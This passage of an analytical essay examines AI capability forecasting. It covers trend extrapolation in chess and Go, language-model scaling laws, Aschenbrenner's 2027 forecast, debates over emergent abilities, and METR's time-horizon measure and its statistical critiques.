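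In the 2021 conversation, Christiano and colleagues struggled to find a forecast on which the two views differed. Christiano offered to predict any measure Yudkowsky cared about, such as the money AI earns or the jobs it does, and complained that Yudkowsky would not name one. This is a weakness in Yudkowsky's case, because a theory that predicts steady progress until a final leap gets no support from the years before the leap. The theory could still be true, though, and those years are weak evidence against it for the same reason.

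Astral Codex Ten quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern on a different problem with trend lines. Go programs before AlphaGo relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses a move by simulating many possible continuations. Gwern points out that this method had stalled, and that in 2021 programs using it alone still could not beat human champions. Progress stayed on trend only because researchers found a new method. As with Kurzweil's chain of technologies, a forecaster who extended the line would have got the date about right without knowing what would sustain the trend, or whether anything would.

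### Why steady progress comes as a shock

In both chess and transatlantic flight, smooth progress crossed a threshold that mattered to someone. A chess program whose rating rises from 1,800 to 2,100 still loses nearly every game to a grandmaster, so the grandmaster has little reason to notice. Language models similarly improve smoothly at predicting text, but Gwern notes that one can't tell from a particular accuracy score which new skills will come with it.

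The time programs take to cross the human range of skill varies widely. According to AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, chess programs needed about four decades to get from beating beginners to beating Kasparov. Brundage thinks that humans may occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill, since hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. Even a narrow band can take decades to cross if programs improve slowly.

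Progress inside a company can also become public all at once. DeepMind announced AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui on 27 January 2016, more than three months after the match, and kept improving the program until it played Lee. DeepMind's staff could compare each version with the one before, but the public saw only two results, and anyone who judged AlphaGo by the Fan Hui games was judging an outdated version.

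Few people followed the public measurements of progress in chess and Go. Yamashita's forecast had been available for more than four years when AlphaGo won, but *Wired* had printed Coulom's guess instead. Nobody kept Go records as detailed as the Swedish chess list. People outside the field had no particular reason to look at either, so the first data point they saw was the defeat of a champion.

Small gains in reliability can have large effects on long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must succeed, and errors strike independently. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes the task with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 37 percent. At 99.9 percent per step, the probability is 90 percent. If developers halve the error rate every year, the results look like this:

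| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step | 8% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Success on 100 steps | 0.02% | 2% | 13% | 37% | 61% | 78% |

Between years 1 and 4, the score on single steps rises from 96 to 99.5 percent, which looks like a small gain on a nearly solved benchmark. Over the same three years, the system goes from almost always failing the whole task to succeeding more than half the time. Real systems differ from this calculation because they can sometimes fix their mistakes. If the system with a 1 percent error rate per step fixed half of its errors, its success rate on the whole task would rise from 37 to 61 percent.

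Yudkowsky similarly called a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of road situations "economically almost worthless". He thought language models had few uses at the time because they were not quite right and not quite complete. Christiano thought the bigger problem was that they were still "really dumb". If Christiano was right, making models more reliable on easy steps would not be enough, because they would still be unable to do some steps at all.

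### Trends found after the event

All of these explanations can be abused, because after any surprise somebody can search for a measure on which it looks smooth, and any steadily rising series becomes a straight line if the scale is stretched the right way. Yudkowsky suspected something like this when Christiano measured progress in Go in stones, and asked whether somebody had searched the past for "a hindsightful metric". Christiano could answer that the graph he was using dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. But during the conversation, his estimate of how far AlphaGo Zero was ahead of schedule rose from about five years to about ten, mostly because he switched from counting stones to comparing Elo ratings.

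The choice of curve matters as much as the choice of measure. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Grace calculates that it was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one. The hyperbola fits the growth of earlier warships better, but it also implied infinitely large ships by about the late 1860s. No one built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for some forty years.

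A trend is better evidence when someone chose the measure and the curve before the result was known. The Swedish association had been publishing chess ratings for more than a decade when Kasparov lost, and Yamashita made his Go forecast in 2011. But Brundage found only a few other extrapolations for Go, so Yamashita's near miss is weak evidence of how often the method works.

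## Scaling laws and Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2027

Moravec and Kurzweil had no measured rate for converting computing power into ability. In 2020, researchers found part of such a rate for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to the results of many training runs. These formulas relate how well a model predicts text to its size, the amount of training data and the computing power used to train it.

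### Prediction loss and the power law

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. It gives every possible token a probability. Its loss on one prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and its prediction loss is the average over many predictions. A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, which means it is as uncertain as someone choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. Nobody could perfectly predict everything people write, so even the best possible model would have a loss above zero.

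Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was a co-author. They found that loss follows a power law in model size, in data and in computing power, provided the other two are not in short supply. The layout of the network mattered little. For computing power C, used as efficiently as possible, they fitted this formula:

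L = (3.1 × 10<sup>8</sup> / C)<sup>0.050</sup>

The unit of C is the petaflop-day, or 8.64 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Because the exponent is small, ten times the computing power lowers the loss by only about 11 percent. Halving the loss takes about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) times as much computing power. The relation is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes, and it held across eight orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

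Kaplan and colleagues knew that the line had to level off. They recommended putting most of any extra computing power into larger models and little into more data. They calculated that at around 10,000 petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, the predicted loss would fall below what so little data could support. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, used roughly 10 to 50 times that much computing power, but by then other researchers had corrected the advice.

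For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models. Kaplan's team had recommended using ten times the computing power to train a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much data. The DeepMind team found that both should grow equally, by a factor of about 3.2. The earlier experiments had mostly used very small models, and their training settings had made short runs perform worse than necessary. To test their finding, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly beat DeepMind's older model Gopher, which had four times as many parameters but was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same computing power.

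Their formula for the loss contained an error of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. The faulty formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. Their corrected version implies about 20:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43 / D<sup>0.3658</sup>

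N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term, 1.82, is the floor, an estimate of how unpredictable the text itself is. The table applies the formula to models with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Computing power (Chinchilla = 1) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Distance above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 2.63 | 0.81 |
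| 1/100 | 7 billion | 140 billion | 2.17 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.97 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.89 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.85 | 0.03 |

Using a hundred times Chinchilla's computing power lowers the loss by only 4 percent, and another hundredfold increase lowers it by 2 percent. The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the data, since the largest model in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. The floor is also uncertain by about 0.03, as much as the gap between the loss and the floor in the last row.

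However, small differences in loss can matter a great deal. By this formula, Gopher's loss is 2.00 and Chinchilla's is 1.97. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher.

### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner used these regularities to make a forecast for 2027. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, OpenAI fired him in April 2024, which he says was because he had shared a safety document with outside experts. He then launched an AGI investment fund alongside *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page series of essays, so he had a financial interest in the forecast. The argument for the forecast is in the first chapter of the series, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*.

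Aschenbrenner counts progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the savings from better algorithms. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with a tenth of the computing power, that counts as one order of magnitude of progress. He estimates that computing power and algorithms each add about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute grows about tenfold a year. That comes to nearly five orders of magnitude between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027.

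| | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019 to 2023 | Forecast for GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude | 2, perhaps 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |
| Removed handicaps | from raw text predictor to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

The last row covers what he calls "unhobbling", which means removing handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. For example, a model does much better at mathematics if it can write out its working before it answers. He reports that METR, an organization that tests AI models, found that further training and better tools raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of tasks from 5 to nearly 40 percent, although the underlying model stayed the same.

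He uses the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to convert orders of magnitude into abilities. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. By this measure, a second step of the same size would lead to models that outperform people with PhDs. Combined with further unhobbling, it would produce a "drop-in remote worker" that a company could take on like a new employee.

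Aschenbrenner therefore found it "strikingly plausible" that models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. In his view, millions of automated researchers could then compress ten years of progress in algorithms into one year or less, with superintelligence soon after. He gave the forecast large error bars and said that progress could stall if companies ran out of data.

### The count so far

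Effective compute has grown at about the predicted rate. The growth factors of Genewein and colleagues amount to 0.57 orders of magnitude a year for hardware and spending together, and 0.48 for algorithms. Companies vary widely around these averages. Epoch AI estimated in June 2025 that xAI's Grok 3 had used over twice as much computing power as Aschenbrenner's trend line implied, while recent OpenAI and Anthropic models had used a third to a half of the implied amount. The largest known training clusters were also behind his schedule, with 100,000 to 150,000 advanced chips instead of about 300,000.

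The figure for algorithms is much less certain than that for computing power. As Aschenbrenner acknowledges, leading companies stopped publishing their improvements, so outsiders have to infer them from prices and published papers. Estimates based on public evidence up to mid-2025 ranged from about 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year.

Aschenbrenner's predictions about unhobbling have held up best, though he could not put a firm number on them. In 2024 he complained that models could not use a computer, mostly did not think before answering, and could not work alone on a long project. By late 2026, models worked as agents on computers, reasoned at length, and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He also expected models to match experts soon on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. The best model he cited scored about 60 percent, while people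 with PhDs in the relevant field scored about 80 percent. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 later reached 87.7 percent.

Aschenbrenner's main prediction has a year left to run. In late 2026, AI wrote most of the code at the leading companies and did a growing share of their research, but it had not replaced their researchers. That is close enough to the forecast to count in its favour, and much closer than most people would have guessed in 2024. But the forecast's success so far does not show that his measure of progress is sound, because one of its three components, unhobbling, has no natural unit. Almost any improvement in how people train or use a model can count as unhobbling, so a forecaster could attribute to it whatever progress the other two components failed to explain.

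### From loss to ability

The yardstick is accurate only if multiplying effective compute by a given factor always raises ability by the same amount. Scaling laws don't establish whether it does. In the table of losses above, the ten-thousandfold increase up to Chinchilla lowers the loss by 0.65, and the next ten-thousandfold increase lowers it by 0.13, a fifth as much. But each increase removes about 81 percent of the remaining distance between the loss and its floor, so by that measure the two steps are equal.

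Kaplan and colleagues suggested that how far the loss is above its floor might be the more meaningful measure, because a small decrease in that distance could bring a large gain in quality. They also warned that smooth improvements in loss could hide what look like qualitative changes in ability.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), object to dated forecasts mainly because nobody knows what a given value on a trend line means in practice. In *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, they accept that a line that has been steady for years will often stay straight for another year or two. But they argue that someone can forecast a model's perplexity and still have no idea how well the model will play chess until it exists. They add that better algorithms can make the trend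 line irrelevant.

In *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, they write that small adjustments to current methods might be enough, and that researchers will probably overcome any obstacles that remain. They point out that language models struggled to write coherently in 2019, yet success was not twenty years away. Aschenbrenner still has to answer their objection to defend his 2027 forecast, but the objection doesn't justify confidence in a late date either.

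Researchers have had some success predicting test scores from loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that benchmark results from models of several sizes, trained in several ways, fall on a single curve when plotted against loss. But the relation has limits. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities after a change in the kind of data.

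Another difficulty is how far the forecast extrapolates. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), Brandfonbrener and colleagues predicted the loss on one dataset from the loss on another, extrapolating to about twenty times the computing power. Aschenbrenner's best guess extrapolates a hundred-thousandfold, and to skills such as research, which are much harder to score. METR's later measure of time horizons replaces loss with the length of the tasks a model can complete, which is easier to relate to real work.

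### Emergent abilities

If abilities appear suddenly as models grow, the translation problem is worse, because even a good record of test scores doesn't help predict them. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In the paper's charts, scores stay close to random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rise well above that level. In three-digit addition, for example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 percent right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

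Experts can misjudge whether a larger model will overcome a smaller one's failures. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its design or training method might be to blame. But Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general design, later passed the test without the changes they had proposed.

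Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps result from how the models are scored. If a five-digit answer earns credit only when every digit is right, one error fails the whole answer, as in a task with many steps. A model that gets 60 percent of digits right then scores 8 percent, and one that gets 90 percent right scores 59 percent.

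To test their argument, they rescored GPT-3 models' answers in two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition by the number of wrong tokens, and the curves became much smoother. With more test questions, they also found that smaller models were already slightly better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, more than 92 percent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that gave credit only for choosing the right option. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image-recognition networks just by choosing a harsh enough score.

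The rescoring also has weaknesses. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000, so a score based on the number of wrong digits may not measure arithmetic. They also note that some of the smoother-looking charts use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from 10 to almost 100 percent looks modest. Wei and colleagues had already discussed scoring without partial credit as an explanation for the jumps. They found that loss on several tasks improved while the scores were still flat, but they thought the scoring explained only part of the effect, because jumps also occurred on simple classification tasks.

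Later experiments support a position between the two. Berti and colleagues report that Du and colleagues tested three models repeatedly during training and found that some scores, including ones that gave partial credit, began to rise only once the loss fell below a threshold. Sun and Wang, by contrast, compared thousands of models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp jumps. Averaging may partly explain their result, since combining many models that jump at different points would produce a smooth curve.

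The same survey describes an explanation from Zhao and colleagues (2026) that fits both findings. They trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, differing only in their random starting points. Near the critical size, most models either learned the task or failed, and the share that learned it grew smoothly with size. A company that trains one very large model could therefore see a real jump in ability even though the odds of success had been rising steadily. The experiment used small models and artificial tasks, so it is uncertain how often this happens in the largest models.

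Aschenbrenner cites Schaeffer's result to support his argument, along with OpenAI's finding of a consistent trend in coding performance over a millionfold range of computing power up to GPT-4. This evidence weakens the claim that abilities are unpredictable in principle. But a forecaster needs to choose the right score in advance, and a score that improves smoothly may not be the one people care about. For example, the share of digits a model gets right in a sum may rise smoothly, but someone who asks for a sum usually wants the whole answer to be correct.

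### The wall of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had long championed scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Scaling laws describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Many commentators concluded that AI progress had stalled.

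A shortage of data was one reason to believe it. Aschenbrenner had warned of a "data wall" a few months earlier. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on over 15 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl, a large copy of the web, held about 30 trillion without duplicates. The model in the last row of the table of losses, which is within the range of computing power he expected for 2027, requires 140 trillion. Companies often want even more than 20 tokens per parameter because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Developers can repeat their data, but Aschenbrenner says the benefit almost disappears after 16 repetitions.

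Extra computing power can partly make up for a shortage of training data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that with a fixed set of 200 million tokens, making models larger helped little under the usual training recipe. With stronger safeguards against memorizing the data, results again improved smoothly as models grew, and combining the predictions of several models improved them further. The returns still diminished, and the experiment was tiny by commercial standards.

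The other reason was that each further tenfold increase in computing power costs much more than the last and, according to the formula for loss, brings a smaller gain. Aschenbrenner expected a cluster with 100 times GPT-4's computing power to cost tens of billions of dollars, and one with 1,000 times GPT-4's to cost over $100 billion.

Developers responded to the wall by training models to reason. A developer gives a model problems with answers that a computer can check, lets it write out long attempts, and rewards the attempts that succeed. The model can then use more computing power on a question by thinking for longer. OpenAI had released a preview of its first such model, o1, in September 2024, two months before the reports about Orion. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method, which had raised a model's score on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics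 competition, from 15.6 to 71 percent without further pre-training.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and the company's AIME results give some support to both sides. GPT-4.5 solved 37 percent of the problems, against 9 percent for the older GPT-4o, so more pre-training still helped. But o3-mini, a far cheaper model trained to reason, solved 87 percent. Pre-training had become an inefficient way to improve this kind of ability, as those who spoke of a wall had suspected. Any of them who meant that AI progress as a whole would stall were wrong, as the agents of 2026 show.

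Aschenbrenner had named this kind of training as a key research problem and guessed that companies would solve it. The trend in ability continued, as it had in Go, because researchers found a new method as the old one was reaching its limits. The scaling laws for pre-training could not have predicted that, and they do not show how much the new method will improve ability. It is easiest to apply in mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, and harder in fields where good work is a matter of judgment.

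Spending still has a limit, though it is now further off. Aschenbrenner himself argued that spending could not keep growing at this rate much beyond clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion, and that chips and algorithms would also yield fewer easy gains. He concluded that if this decade's rapid growth did not produce AGI within five to ten years, AGI might be a long way off.

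## METR's time horizon curve

Prediction loss and effective compute don't directly measure what a model can do at work. In March 2025, METR proposed a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. For example, a model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take an expert two hours.

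The chart of time horizons against release dates became one of the most quoted in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a critical essay, notes that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The measure suits the argument from the curve better than computing power or chess ratings do because it measures practical work that includes some of the skills an AI would need to do AI research.

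### From timed tasks to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four file names, take seconds. One task of about an hour is to work out from examples alone how data is converted from one format to another, and write a program that does it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The longest task takes 30 hours.

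To find out how long each task takes, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, with tools that let it run programs and see the results. Software marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve for each model, which gives the probability p of completing a task of length t:

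p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)<sup>β</sup>)

This is the Elo formula with a task in place of the opponent. The fit chooses two numbers for each model. One is h, the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The other is β, which sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. To find the 80% horizon, one looks for the length at which p is 0.8, which is h / 4<sup>1/β</sup>. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A β of 0.86 makes them five times shorter, and gives these results for a model with a 50% horizon of two hours:

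| Length of task | 2 minutes | 24 minutes | 2 hours | 4 hours | 10 hours | 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 97% | 80% | 50% | 36% | 20% | 7% |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of a task, though people often misread it as the time an AI can work without supervision. It adds that AI agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed. The task also has to be one coherent piece of work, so solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times.

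A model's chance of success varies among tasks near its time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knew in advance which tasks the model could do could therefore get more from it than the 50 percent success rate suggests.

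### From seven months to under four

The oldest model on the curve, GPT-2 from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential to the models between them and found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this rate more than the horizon of any single model, because if the tasks happen to be easy for AI, every model's measured horizon is too long but the doubling time hardly changes.

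They also noticed that o3 was above the long-run trend, which suggested that progress had sped up in 2024. In January 2026, METR released a larger set of tasks and measured 14 models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the results:

| | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
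| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimated doubling time since 2019 barely changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for models released before 2023. The estimate since 2023 fell by a fifth, mostly because the tasks had changed. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, and GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The exact rate therefore depends on who picks the tasks and how. But growth has been faster since 2024 on both the old and new tasks, so the choice of tasks does not fully account for the acceleration.

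A horizon that doubles every seven months is about 3.3 times as long after a year, and one that doubles every three and a half months is nearly 11 times as long. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, predicted that the faster pace would not last beyond 2026 or 2027. The post credited the acceleration to reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Companies had been scaling up this training from a small base, and it could no longer grow so quickly once it took a large share of their computing power.

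METR kept using an exponential curve. It had found that a straight line and a hyperbola both fitted the original data worse, and it saw no slowdown that would justify a sigmoid. A sigmoid's ceiling is also hard to estimate from the early part of the curve. Researchers at the Wharton School nevertheless fitted a sigmoid.

Time horizons grew faster in early 2026 than Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's staff, had forecast. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40. The longest at the time was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. In March, Cotra conceded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too conservative.

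But by then, METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR estimated the time horizon of the next record holder, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added this model to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

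METR addressed the problem in November with a new suite that includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. The update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results as reported by The Information, which are that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

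A working week is about 40 hours, and Cotra had put the chance of passing that level by the end of the year at only one in five. The comparison is rough because the forecast referred to the older tasks. Still, the slowdown predicted in *METR Time Horizons* had not happened by November 2026, though the prediction covers another year.

### A working month and a working year

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Their central estimate for reaching it was mid-2029 on the long-run trend. If progress instead followed the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, they expected it in 2027 or even late 2026.

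The same calculation can start from Mythos Preview's time horizon of 16 hours. The number of doublings needed is log<sub>2</sub>(target / 16), with the target in hours, and the wait is that number times the doubling time.

| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait at 3.6 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working week, 40 hours | 1.3 | 5 months | 9 months |
| Working month, 167 hours | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
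| Working year, 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 25 months | 49 months |

Counting from spring 2026, the horizon would reach a month in spring 2027 at the faster rate and in spring 2028 at the slower one. It would reach a year in about mid-2028 or mid-2030. The faster rate also implies a horizon of a working week by autumn 2026, which matches the result for GPT-6 Astra. The match is less impressive than a successful forecast, because METR's estimate of 3.6 months is already based partly on models from 2026.

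The forecast also depends on Mythos Preview's true horizon, which is uncertain. At the faster rate, a horizon of one working month is about 15 months away if the true horizon was 8.5 hours, and about six months away if it was 55 hours. Reaching a working month at 80% reliability, where the horizon is five times shorter, takes another 2.3 doublings, or about eight more months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one.

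Neither endpoint is superintelligence. A model with a one-year horizon would complete half of the software projects that would take one skilled professional new to the project a year, though METR's suite has no projects that long. That standard is well below the best humans in every field, and further below the tens of thousands of coordinated experts in Genewein and colleagues' definition. METR's axis can't represent such a group because it measures one person's working time.

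Extending the time horizon curve cannot show when AI will pass from the level of good professionals to superintelligence. Kwa and colleagues point out that a future AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon, meaning that it would succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length. A system that only matched human experts at everything could therefore have the same time horizon as one that was far better than they are. Nobody can place a task on the chart, either, if no human has ever completed it.

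The curve therefore gives little support to the direct version of the argument, but a horizon of a month or a year might be enough for the indirect version. Kwa and colleagues picked a month partly because new employees often need about that long before they contribute much. They also cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that an AI able to do any task better than most knowledgeable people given a month to do it would exceed humans at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. But Ngo meant all tasks, and Kwa and colleagues warn that their forecast covers only software.

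*METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons would reach about six months in early 2028 on the fast trend, and that this would roughly double the pace of a company's research. The second estimate is a guess about premise 3, and the curve contains no data on it. A company could have an AI that completes long programming projects and still depend on people to decide which projects are worth doing.

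### Guessed times and missing tasks

The data are weakest for the longest tasks, which matter most for these extrapolations. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the length of the other 26. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29 percent of the task lengths in the whole suite came from an expert's estimate because METR had no valid human measurement.

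In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much this matters by treating each human time as uncertain and carrying that uncertainty through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would multiply or divide them by 2.3.

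Counting people's failed attempts also raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. METR had averaged the times of only the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are for a typical professional.

An error of this kind moves the forecast earlier or later by a fixed amount. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the faster rate. The error would matter more if its size differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks. In that case, METR would have underestimated the lengths of the long tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than it reports.

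The choice of people to time makes a larger difference than the averaging. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The AI models succeeded as often as one would expect from the contractors' times, but less often than one would expect from the staff's. So a model with a horizon of a working day may be able to do only jobs that take an experienced employee half an hour to an hour and a half.

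METR accepts this and advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. It says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. But the distinction does not affect the doubling time if the ratio between newcomers' and insiders' completion times stays the same for longer tasks. That ratio may well change, because a newcomer spends much of the first day learning how a project works, and this learning takes up a smaller share of a month-long task.

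### Ten times longer is not always ten times harder

On METR's chart, going from 3 minutes to 30 looks the same as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because both are a factor of ten. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, found that the second step is much harder for AI. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve and fitted it to the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks.

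The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that stretch, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI, so a small gain in ability can move a model's horizon across most of it. To check that they were not just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian fitted their models without certain groups of tasks, then predicted the results on those tasks. Their predictions beat the standard method's on all 12 measures, although many of the differences were small compared with their uncertainty.

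Most of the improvement came from GPT-4-era models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new methods give nearly the same results. The finding therefore makes the progress of 2023 and early 2024 look less impressive than it does on METR's chart. It doesn't do the same for the growth from half an hour to many hours, where each doubling requires a larger gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute that the measured horizons grew exponentially.

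They also estimated each model's general ability at the tasks without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates nearly matched METR's published horizons, more closely than their own improved horizons did. So METR's chart may be a good record of AI's ability at software tasks even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the relation between human time and difficulty should stay straight beyond the 30 hours that the 228 tasks cover, which makes it riskier to extend the line. Difficulty might flatten again between tasks that take a week and tasks that take a month, and then horizons would shoot up without much gain in ability. It is just as possible that difficulty rises steeply, in which case horizons would grow more slowly even if AI kept improving at the same pace.

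Gregory Lewis (2026) takes this objection further in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. Lewis argues that no measure of AI has a unit that always stands for the same amount of ability, the way a degree Celsius does for heat. Without such a unit, Lewis contends, nobody can say whether AI ability is growing exponentially or stalling. Chalmers had made a similar point about rescaling measures of intelligence.

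The objection refutes the claim that AI gets twice as capable every few months. It is weaker against a forecast that AI will complete month-long software projects by 2028, because anyone can check that forecast without a scale of ability. An employer deciding whether to give an AI a month's work cares whether it can finish, and doesn't need to know how much more intelligent it is than last year's model.

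### Reliability

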